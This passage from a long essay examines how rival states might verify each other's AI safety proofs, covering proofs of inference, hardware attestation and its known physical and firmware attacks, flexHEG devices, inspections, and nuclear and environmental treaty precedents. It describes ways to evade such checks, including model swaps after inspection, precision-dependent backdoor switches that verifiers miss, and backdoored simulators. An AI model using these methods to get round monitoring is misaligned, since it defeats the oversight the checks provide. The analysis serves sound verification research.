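A state could run the right file and still not be running the system the proof describes. A language model with the same weights behaves very differently under different instructions, and it can do much more harm if it has tools such as a web browser or a program that controls a pump. The state may also have other models it never mentioned. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". She thinks zero-knowledge proofs, supply-chain security and confidential computing, which runs software in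 a protected part of a chip, are relevant to the problem.

### Proving a sample of the answers

With a proof of inference, the checking state can confirm that a particular answer came from the system described in the safety proof, without trusting any of its rival's hardware. It learns nothing about answers that come without a proof of inference.

Proving every answer would cost too much, but the two states could agree to prove a random sample. The proving state would commit to each answer as the model produces it, and the checking state would later pick one in a hundred for a proof. At Sable's overhead of 41 to 50 times, this adds 41 to 50 per cent to the computing bill. If 300 answers came from a different model, the chance that the sample misses all of them is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. If only one did, the chance is 99 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at catching a state that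 routinely uses another model, but would probably miss one that saves it for a single important occasion.

The sample also comes from the answers that the state chose to log. Someone still has to check the wires and machines to confirm that these answers, and nothing else, reached the pump. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple call purely cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and argue that security has to be grounded in hardware. The cost has come down, but the argument for hardware doesn't depend on it.

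### Attestation by secure hardware

Many processors can already produce evidence about the software they run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter it. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, a process called attestation.

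In outline, the checking state begins an attestation check by sending a fresh random number, so that its rival can't replay an old reply. The rival's processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash and the number with a secret key that stays inside the chip. The checking state then uses a certificate from the manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the hash with the one it expects. For AI, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computation have to supply a similar signed report. If the attested software includes a program that loads only the committed weights, the signature ties the commitment to a running machine. The same program could also prevent changes to the model's instructions and its list of tools.

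In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built from Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs. It can attest, for example, that a certain model produced the replies in a chat session. It doesn't reveal the model, and it adds less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations. They also used a formal tool to confirm that their protocol is secure, but their analysis assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described, and it leaves out physical attacks.

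Physical attacks are the main concern between rivals, because the proving state owns the building and can open the machines. In October 2025, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* confirmed that researchers had defeated the protection by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. AMD said it planned no fix because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. SecurityWeek reports that the same attack works on Intel's latest equivalent and also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside it.

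Some attacks don't require physical access. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (Tom's Hardware) describes one in which a dishonest owner changes the machine's startup firmware so that it skips two steps that lock the memory settings. The owner can then read the protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) finds that adding GPUs to a protected system gives attackers more places to attack.

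AMD's decision is reasonable for its usual customers, who rent machines from a cloud company and mostly want protection from hackers and curious staff. A hostile government has more time, money and motive than either. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which hold the keys, are also American companies, so if China were checking an American AI, it would have to believe that the American government couldn't make them sign a false report. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Attestation therefore adds the manufacturer to the trusted base, and that manufacturer is likely to be from one of the two countries.

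In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the RAND research institute and others, Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider security features of this kind the most precise way to see what AI chips are doing, but doubt that those in current and next-generation chips are robust. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technologies in 2024. Software updates usually can't fix hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion.

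### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Another idea is to put a separate device next to the AI chip instead of changing the chip itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call their version a flexHEG. It has a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and can report on its use or enforce rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering. The whole design would be open source. Ammann and Dalrymple are among its four designers, and ARIA commissioned the work, so the flexHEG is in a sense the missing hardware half of the original Safeguarded AI plan. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on the engineering, covers options from firmware changes to redesigned chips.

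Both rivals would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the rivals could vet an existing design, develop a new one together, or each build half. If each built half, all data would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each side. The device would lock if their outputs differed, which would prevent either side from using a hidden backdoor in its own processor. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, and Aarne and Petrie propose nesting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

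This looks like the best of the hardware proposals for two states that each trust only themselves. Its weakest part is the enclosure. Engineers can prove properties of a processor's logic, but Aarne and Petrie concede that physical defences are much less suited to proof and that existing ones may be inadequate for such high stakes.

The factory is another place to cheat. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors to take apart and examine about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one is

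$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If ten devices are compromised, the chance that sampling finds one is only about 1 per cent. A state that wants to train a huge model in secret needs many compromised devices, so sampling has a real chance of catching it. But Aarne and Petrie note that breaking the rules on how a model is used could take just a few, and stealing a model perhaps only one.

None of this is ready yet. Aarne and Petrie expect the first flexHEGs to be improvised and possibly unfit for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues treat the flexHEG as a kind of network tap, which records the data passing between chips, and say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Nobody yet has a complete method for inferring from such recordings that a cluster of computers ran only the workload its owner declared.

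### Inspectors

An inspector can check a model's identity by supervising a comparison, but not by looking at a server. Baker and colleagues suggest using small trusted clusters, which are rooms of computers that the checking state supplies and the proving state guards. The checking state can then trust the machines, and the proving state can control what information leaves the room. The cluster could rerun random pieces of declared work and report only whether the results match the originals.

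Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared models. Sensors could measure a data centre's power draw, and an analyst could check whether the declared work accounts for it. This check has a margin of error, so Baker and colleagues consider it suitable only where a small amount of hidden computing would be tolerable. Their whole scheme covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so it could miss a tank controller that fits on a cheap microchip or a few servers running a stolen or forbidden model.

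Finding hidden data centres is harder still. Inspectors could track chips from the factory onwards and follow up satellite images, but Baker and colleagues rate methods that rely on people as the most ready to use: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These methods work less well if a cheating state needs few people or if those people are loyal, and the number needed may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

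In a 2025 assessment, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified, but they expected the methods based on chips, taps and sensors to remain open to circumvention until there was substantial further research. Chantasantitam and colleagues have since shown with a prototype that attestation can work at the scale of language models. Their prototype doesn't address dishonest manufacturers or physical attacks, which were the more serious objections.

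### The comparison with warheads

Nuclear physicists have worked on a similar problem. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that each object presented is a real warhead, but measuring it directly could reveal its design. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing each object with a reference warhead without revealing the measurements of either one.

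During the inspection, neutrons would pass through the object into a set of detectors that keep a running count. Beforehand, the host state secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings the total to a fixed public number. If the number is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets 3,200 neutrons through to a certain detector, the host loads that detector with 1,800. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector reads 5,000 on every detector, apart from random noise, and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 4,000 neutrons through to the same detector brings its total to 5,800.

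The host might try to load 1,000 instead, so that the fake also gives 5,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A set prepared for the fake has an even chance of being used on the reference, where it would read 4,200. If the test is repeated several times, a cheating host will almost certainly be caught. In 2016, a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

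The protocol only shows that an object matches the reference, so if the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass. The measurements can't rule this out, so inspectors have to get the reference from a source they have reason to trust, such as a deployed missile that they pick themselves at short notice. A state is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on for its defence.

A commitment to model weights has the same weakness as the reference warhead, because the committed model may be a harmless dummy that nobody uses. Inspectors could check by picking a server that is doing valuable work and having a trusted cluster compare its weights with the commitment, just as they could take a warhead from a deployed missile. The comparison is much easier for files than for warheads, because hashes match exactly or not at all. A match would be good evidence about that server at that moment.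 But a model, unlike a warhead, can be in thousands of places at once, and its owner can replace it minutes after the inspectors leave. Inspections would therefore have to be continuous or very frequent, and the states would also need to know where all the servers are.

### The same file with different arithmetic

Even if the checking state could establish that the machine is running exactly the committed file, the proof may still not describe what the machine does. This is because most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, while chips round after almost every operation.

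Chips normally use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, the whole number after $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, is 16,777,218, so a chip that adds 1 to $2^{24}$ gets $2^{24}$ back. Someone could use this to sabotage the tank. Let the controller be

$$u = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5) + 5(1-D), \qquad D = 2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}.$$

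In exact arithmetic $D$ is 1, the last term disappears, and the interval from 3 to 7 metres is a valid certificate. But a 32-bit chip that calculates $D$ from left to right gets 0, and the controller pumps in an extra 5 metres of water at every step. If the chip uses 64 bits, or subtracts before it adds, $D$ is 1 again and the tank is safe.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) hid switches like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified 98 per cent of test images correctly with a switch off and almost none with it on. All eight verifiers they tested missed the switch that depends on precision and the hardest of three that depend on the order of addition. The eight included β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Another switch came on when a GPU processed images one at a time and went off when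 it processed them in tens. All eight verifiers caught it, but an inspector who tested the network only in batches of ten would have missed it.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof about a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took images for which a verifier had certified a network as robust, and adjusted their brightness until the network was only just robust. They then searched for tiny changes to the images that would alter the running program's answer, which the verifier had ruled out. They succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts across five ways of running the same network. The later work by Szász and colleagues shows that the problem persisted.

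Jia and Rinard reject leaving a safety margin, such as proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because whoever designs the network can make the errors as large as they like. The error in the sabotaged tank is 5 metres.

The remedy is to prove the property for the arithmetic the machine actually uses. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation would be reliable if the machine always added numbers in the same order and the verifier followed that order, with the same precision and rounding. Such verifiers are still at an early stage. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines whether general software verifiers can handle a neural network's code, after earlier attempts had mixed results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses robustness proofs.

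A simpler solution may be to replace floating point with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, provided that nothing overflows. Zero-knowledge systems already convert networks to whole numbers. A state that ran the converted network, as well as proving things about it, would close most of the gap with a small loss of accuracy. Inspectors could also require separate runs to match exactly. Two honest runs of a floating-point model can differ slightly, so inspectors who compare them have to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can exploit.

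### Fetzer's objection

However closely a proof follows the chip's arithmetic, it still concerns a description of the chip. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can therefore never guarantee what a program will do when someone runs it. A mathematician can prove that a program gives the right result on an abstract machine, because axioms define how that machine behaves. But only observation can show whether a physical computer's circuits behave as the axioms require, because that is a question about cause and effect.

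Ten computer scientists sent the journal an angry letter, complaining that Fetzer had misunderstood what people in the field do and claim. The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agreed that proofs are about mathematical models, but pointed out that this is true of all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold has also proved something about a model of the bridge, but the calculation is still useful.

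Barwise seems right about engineering, where a proof removes a large class of mistakes and leaves assumptions about the hardware that people can test separately. But engineers can normally assume that nobody built the hardware to deceive them, and that a chip that has worked for thousands of customers will work for them too. A state checking its rival's system can assume neither, so for every link between the mathematics and the machine, it needs evidence that would be reliable even if the rival had tried to break that link. At present, it would have to get most of this evidence from inspectors and spies.

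### VIPER

The dispute over VIPER shows how much can depend on the word "proved". A British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical equipment, in the 1980s. Its promoters advertised it as having a mathematical proof of its design.

The designers described VIPER at several levels, starting with a short specification of what each instruction should do and ending with the circuit. A complete proof would have shown that each level agrees with the one above it. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used the proof assistant HOL to prove that the second level agrees with the first, but completed only part of the proof for the third. The laboratory relied on other methods for the lower levels, including systematic simulation. Cohn warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that neither a physical chip nor its designers' intentions can be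 the subject of a proof. A review for NASA later concluded that nobody had formally verified the chip as a whole.

Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought a licence for the technology, sued the ministry in 1991 over the claims about the proof. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear it, so no judge decided whether a partial proof plus extensive simulation counts as "proved".

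Two rival states could disagree in good faith about whether a design has been "proved". An engineer might fairly use the word after extensive checking, while a logician would want to see every step. The states would have no court to settle the dispute, and each would suspect the other of choosing a vague word on purpose. They could avoid much of this trouble by listing every link between the specification and the running machine and stating whether each rests on a proof, an attestation, a test or an inspection.

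## Whose model of the world would both sides trust?

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the certified controller runs the tank's pump and uses the arithmetic that the proof assumes. The certificate still assumes that rain, leaks and consumption never change the level by more than 1 metre per step. If the true limit is 1.5 metres, then at a level of 7 the controller removes 1 metre, a storm adds 1.5, and the water rises to 7.5. Another such step takes it to 7.75, and a long storm can push it almost to 8. The checker would still accept the certificate, because the file has not changed.

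In a water company, an engineer has to vouch for the figure of 1 metre. Between rival states, two teams of engineers who suspect each other have to agree on it, and for a general-purpose AI they would have to agree on much more than one number.

### Small errors over many steps

The lower limit that Dalrymple and colleagues give for success in the real world, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, falls quickly as the model gets worse. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, it was about 90 per cent after a thousand steps. With one in a thousand, it is

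$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the controller acts once a minute, a thousand steps take less than 17 hours. Keeping the limit at 99 per cent for a year would require the model to be wrong no more than about once in 52 million steps.

The tank may well do better than this, because a surprise storm does no harm when the water stands at 5 metres. Establishing $\epsilon$ is harder, because no proof supplies it. If the two states watched the tank together and counted the surprises, they would need about 157 million steps in a row without one, or roughly 300 years, to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was no higher than one in 52 million. They would have to rely instead on their understanding of rainfall and pipes, and they can disagree about that.

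Planning can make errors more common. An AI that searches the model for the best-looking plan will tend to find plans that look good partly because the model is wrong about them. An error rate measured during ordinary operation then understates the error rate for the plans the AI chooses.

Ammann wants systems to compare incoming observations with the model while they run. The tank controller could do this easily because it has the water level before and after each step and the amount it pumped. From these it can calculate the disturbance and raise an alarm if the disturbance exceeds 1 metre. At a level of 7 metres, the alarm would come too late to keep the water in range, but it would still give both states a reason to stop relying on the certificate.

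### What could a rival audit?

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. How much a rival could audit is a separate matter:

| Level | World model | What the checking state could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are buried in the AI's training data and design | Almost nothing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, one at a time |
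| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities | The weight it gives to models the state already knows |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Every variable and equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | The proof, and the description of the site |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification alone |

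A Level 1 simulator resembles the network that generated taxiway images for the aircraft controller. The checking state can compare the simulator's predictions with recorded events, but this is another form of testing and can miss the same kinds of failure. The proving state could also plant a backdoor in the simulator instead of in the AI. If the simulator predicts a harmless outcome whenever the AI takes one particular harmful action, a proof that the AI is safe in the simulated world would be valid but would not show that the AI is safe in the real one.

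At Level 2, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether the learned system gives enough credence to specific human-written models, such as those in the scientific literature. A rival could run the same check with its own models. For example, it could submit a model in which the tank's limit is 1.5 metres and see whether the system gives it a probability of 20 per cent or one in a billion. The check would show whether the system gives the rival's model almost no probability, but it wouldn't reveal much about the thousands of other models the system includes. Their probabilities also depend on the training data and on the approximations the system uses when exact calculation is infeasible, as it usually is.

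Level 3 probably suits rivals best, since their experts can argue over the model line by line. Auditing the tank's equation takes a minute, but a model of a national power grid could take years, and each side would want its own people to do it. Ammann expects this kind of work to become the bottleneck. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and odd cases. A checking state could use such tools, although it would be wise to build its own.

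A model is a sound abstraction of physics if it allows for everything that can physically happen. The tank's model ignores the motion of the water molecules and predicts only that the next level lies between $x+u-1$ and $x+u+1$. It is sound if no possible motion of the molecules leads to a level outside that interval. Such a model is attractive to rivals because they already agree about physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think that the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification could require the AI to keep the system within those domains. They admit the computation would be immense, and propose building such models in layers, from particles up to fluids.

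Even with a finished Level 4 proof, a rival would have to inspect the site, because the laws of physics don't determine how much land drains into the tank or whether someone has connected a second pipe.

Level 5 avoids all these questions but covers very little. A limit on the controller's outputs can hold in every possible world, but no controller can keep the water between 3 and 7 metres in a world with big enough storms. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels, for instance by using strict models of its sensors and weaker ones of its interactions with people.

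### People without predictions

People are the hardest part of most world models to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which lists everything people might do without assigning probabilities. The proof then has to hold for every action on the list.

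The tank's model lets the townspeople open every tap at once, none at all, or any pattern in between, and the certificate covers all of these cases. The rival can therefore trust the model without accepting a theory of how people use water. It only has to accept that they can't draw more than the pipe will carry, which it can check by measuring the pipe.

The method fails when people can take actions that no controller can compensate for. If a maintenance worker can open a drain valve, the list of possible actions includes draining the tank, and no controller passes. The modeller then has to assume that nobody will open the valve without permission. This is a prediction about people after all, and the checking state would have to accept it about its rival's employees.

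This problem is worse for an AI that talks to people. If the model allows readers to respond in any way, some reader might respond to a harmless sentence by starting a war, so the proof fails for every possible output. A specification could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, and Ammann's thesis includes specifications of this kind. But that comparison requires some account of how people respond to what the AI tells them, and treating their responses as nondeterministic was supposed to make such an account unnecessary.

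### Proving safety under both models

Now let the two states disagree about the tank. The proving state claims that the disturbance never exceeds 1 metre, and the checking state claims that it can reach 1.5. Neither has to win the argument. For a gain $k$ and a disturbance of at most $D$, the water stays between 3 and 7 metres if

$$2\,|1-k| + D \le 2.$$

The original gain of 0.5 fails when $D = 1.5$, but a gain of 0.75 works, because $0.25 \cdot 2 + 1.5 = 2$. The checking state's model includes every disturbance that the proving state considers possible, so this one proof covers both models.

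The new, more cautious controller needs a pump with 50% more capacity, because at 7 metres it removes 1.5 metres of water instead of 1. If the gain is secret, the certificate also reveals more about it, because the range that a proof reveals narrows from 0.5–1.5 to 0.75–1.25.

If the limit rises to 2 metres, only a gain of exactly 1 works. Above 2 metres, no controller can guarantee that the level stays within the safe range, because the disturbance alone spreads the next level over more than the range's 4 metres. A checking state that wanted to block the agreement could therefore do so by insisting on a limit of 2.1 metres.

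Sometimes neither model is more cautious than the other. Suppose the states agree on a disturbance of at most 1 metre but disagree about the pump. The proving state says that the pump moves all the water the controller requests. The checking state says that it moves only a quarter, so that $x' = x + \tfrac14 u + d$. At 7 metres, the controller must request the removal of 1 to 3 metres under the first model and 4 to 12 metres under the second. Each model allows a safe controller, but no controller can be safe at 7 metres under both unless it already has information about which pump is there, so the sensible response is to measure the pump.

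The number of models can also grow quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no disputes give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. If the two sides dispute a number, the verifier can treat it as another input with a range, as it does the water level, and cover all the values at once. But the extra range loosens the verifier's bounds, and the proof may fail for that reason alone.

The states could instead average the models by giving each one a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues allow this, and Ammann wants her programme's modelling languages to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. The second kind looks much safer between rivals. If each model of the disturbance gets a probability of one half, the gain of 0.5 is safe with a probability of at least 50 per cent. Neither side has any reason to believe that figure, since each thinks its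 own model is right.

### The acid rain model

Governments that distrusted each other have occasionally relied on the same model. In the 1970s, sulphur from European power stations was falling on other countries' lakes and forests, on both sides of the Iron Curtain. According to IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, a Soviet initiative with strong Norwegian support led to the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. UNECE (2019), the United Nations commission that hosts the convention, says European countries had been cooperating on the science long before treaty talks began. Their need to compare data led to a joint programme for monitoring air pollution.

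The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna with members from East and West, developed the RAINS model in 1984. *Acid Rain*, a chapter on the model's history, describes its three parts, which cover how pollution is produced, how it moves through the atmosphere and how it affects the environment. A policymaker could choose a country's energy use and pollution controls and see the results. *Some lessons from the use of the RAINS model in international negotiations* describes a later version that covers four pollutants and three environmental problems together.

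In 1994, the negotiators of a new sulphur agreement adopted IIASA's method of finding the cheapest way to distribute emission cuts among countries. IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* adds that later versions of IIASA's model shaped agreements in 1999 and 2012, and that IIASA is now the convention's official modelling centre. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* claims that many participants saw the model as non-partisan and fair because every party got the same information. IIASA is praising its own work, but governments kept using the model for decades.

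A good model wasn't enough by itself, and governments could manage without one. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that governments agreed on the first cuts in 1985 without an integrated model, and that attitudes to such models differed between Europe and North America. RAINS favoured countries that had built up expertise early and could shape the policy. Latecomers such as Spain tended to experience that policy as a constraint. RAINS also couldn't determine how much damage to a lake was acceptable, and rival states would have the same trouble deciding what counts as harm from an AI.

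The most important lesson for AI is that the countries measured together before they relied on a common model. Its predictions were still checked against readings from monitoring stations, so a mistake could be found and corrected in the next agreement. With a dangerous AI, the first sign of an error in the model might be a disaster. Modelling sulphur also doesn't change how it drifts, but a state that has studied the agreed world model can design its AI to exploit the gaps.

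### The seabed mining model

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973, and by 1978 about 150 countries had settled most of the issues. Private companies hoped to mine copper, cobalt, nickel and manganese from the ocean floor, but the delegates still couldn't agree on the fees, royalties and profit shares that the miners should pay to the international community. Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador, chaired the talks on finance. His experts needed common assumptions about what mining would cost, and they took them from a computer model by J. D. Nyhart and his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

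Nyhart's team hadn't built the model for these talks. Academics, government scientists and representatives of the major mining consortia had already criticised it at conferences, and the team had revised it in response. It had more than 150 main parameters, each with a documented estimate. The first run gave miners a return of 18 per cent. Rich countries had claimed that their companies couldn't afford the proposed payments, and poor countries had hoped for vast revenues, so the result pleased no delegation. That made it hard to argue that the model was biased towards any of them.

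Koh then got the delegates to use the model. At a seminar that Quakers and Methodists hosted on neutral ground, Norway's delegate suggested running his own proposal through it. Nyhart's team found plausible conditions under which the proposal would give returns that Norway would reject. India's delegate asked about his own, which did at least as badly. Both countries changed their proposals. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, argues that an independent, credible model lets negotiators leave an entrenched position without conceding anything to an opponent. He adds that a model may be irrelevant where basic values clash.

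In his outline of the conference, Koh describes how the finance talks narrowed from about 140 delegations to some 30 experts and then to four negotiators. Most governments presumably never studied the model and relied on the few people who had. The resulting terms survived, and although the United States ultimately refused to sign the convention, it did so for other reasons.

The negotiators agreed on the forecast, but it was wrong. Two years after the conference finished, Broadus and Hoagland (1984) observed that the economic prospects for seabed mining "seem to be crumbling". In March 2025, delegates were still working on the rules under which mining could begin, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025). The mistake did little damage because the negotiators had only divided up profits that never came. If two states agreed on an equally mistaken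 model of how an AI affects a power grid, both could accept a certificate based on it and the grid could still collapse.

An outsider like Nyhart's team would also be harder to find. A university can estimate the price of a mining ship from public information, but not the effects of an AI in a military network it has never seen. The people who have seen it work for one of the two sides.

### The formula for nuclear tests

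In the third case, rivals disagreed about a model for years, and the disagreement led to accusations of cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Detecting explosions of that size and telling them apart from earthquakes was easy, but estimating their size was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*.

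van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain the calculation. Seismologists first average the strength of the signal at many stations around the world to get a magnitude $M$. They then find the yield $q$, in kilotons, from

$$M = A + B \log_{10} q + \text{bias correction}.$$

The numbers $A$ and $B$ come from past explosions of known size. The American formula relies on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet sites is colder, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there, and the correction has to allow for this.

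A small mistake in the correction greatly changes the estimated yield. If $B$ is about 0.8, which is realistic, leaving out a correction of 0.2 multiplies the estimate by $10^{0.2/0.8}$, or about 1.8. A legal test of 150 kilotons then looks like an illegal one of about 270. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

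Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the neglect of geology for false claims that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued instead that President Carter's administration introduced the correction for geology in 1977 to avoid a confrontation, and that tests that had looked like 300 kilotons then counted as legal. The Alaskan test is strong evidence for the correction because it showed the effect nine years before the treaty existed. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random scatter would explain.

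Once both sides had ratified the treaty, each was to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct area. Those yields would have helped to settle the correction, but several American senators didn't want to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The exchange took place in June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect.

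In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed reveals the yield. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that distant seismic stations weren't accurate enough and described how the American government had turned to CORRTEX instead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, credits the experiment with the ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in December 1990. The treaty's final rules used both seismic and CORRTEX measurements.

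Van der Vink and Paine put less weight on the technical side and argue that American governments that wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons exaggerated the uncertainties to delay a complete ban. Paine wasn't neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that favoured a ban. But a state that dislikes an agreement on AI could easily exaggerate uncertainties too, because every world model contains some uncertain number that an opponent can call a fatal flaw.

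This precedent is the most useful one for AI because the two sides were enemies and a joint experiment helped where years of argument hadn't. Two states could settle the dispute over the tank's pump in the same way, each bringing its own instruments, and could do the same for many other physical parts of a world model. But the users of an AI and the software around it change constantly, whereas the geology of Kazakhstan doesn't change from year to year. Nor can anyone stage a war to test a model of one. Even for the tank, a year of joint measurements would show only the largest storm of that year, while the proof requires a limit that holds for every future storm.

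Seismic waves also cross borders, so independent scientists could do their own calculations and challenge official ones, even though the American values of $A$ and $B$ were secret. They have no comparable signal from inside a rival state's computers.

### Shaded models and secret ones

Both states have reasons to distort the world model. The state proving its AI safe gains from mild assumptions, such as small storms and operators who follow the rules, because it can then prove the AI safe without reducing its performance. The state checking the proof may gain from harsh assumptions, which force its rival to use a weaker AI or reveal more about its system.

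A false number in the proving state's model is easier to catch than an omission, because the other side can dispute the number or ask for a measurement. If the model leaves out a second pump, nothing in the equation looks suspicious. The state could also try many models that fit the available data and present the one in which its AI is provably safe. The states can prevent this by agreeing on the model before the proving state commits to its AI. For a similar reason, an auditor should draw the test questions only after the commitment.

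Necula's defence, in which the distrustful party writes the statement, only partly helps here. The checking state can't write an accurate model of a waterworks it has never visited, but it could write a crude, pessimistic one and require a proof in both that model and its rival's. The crude model only has to include what the checking state worries about, such as a second pump.

An accurate model is also a valuable secret. A model of a power grid that is good enough for a safety proof would show an enemy planning an attack which failures would bring the grid down. Cryptography can hide some of the model. The proving state could commit to a secret disturbance limit $D$ as well as a secret gain $k$, then prove in zero knowledge that $D \ge 1.5$ and that $2|1-k| + D \le 2$. The checking state would learn that the limit lies between 1.5 and 2 metres and is at least as cautious as its own. The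 proving state could also prove that the hidden limit covers every disturbance that a jointly sealed gauge has recorded.

This works because both sides can see the equation and only the numbers are hidden. If the equation were secret too, the checking state couldn't tell whether it included the second pump. For a tank, publishing the equation does little harm. But for a power grid or a military network, the layout, meaning which parts depend on which, is often the most sensitive information, and it is also what a rival most needs to see to notice an omission. Inspectors could use a trusted computer to compare the hidden layout with the real site, but they would have to visit the site and would remember what they saw.

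### Does every method have this problem?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. They also argue that good enough models of the world must be possible if AI is as dangerous as people fear, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and it could hardly do so in a world too chaotic to predict.

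An AI may be able to cause harm without having a model of the world accurate enough for a safety proof. It needs only one plan that works, and it can correct the plan as it goes along, whereas a proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose and everything that might happen in response. Even if an accurate enough model exists, it may exist only inside the AI's weights, where neither state can read it, or the state with the better AI may have a model that its rival can't audit.

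Tests and proofs both rest on assumptions, but those assumptions fail in different ways. Testing a real water tank for a year assumes that the next year will be similar. The test includes the actual storms, the pump and any forgotten drain valve, whether or not anybody wrote them down. A proof covers infinitely many cases that the test never reached, but it includes only the parts that the modeller remembered. A checking state should therefore ask for a long operating record from sealed instruments alongside the proof certificate, and treat any disturbance above the agreed limit as grounds for withdrawing its acceptance, even if no water has spilled.

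## Could rivals agree on a safety specification?

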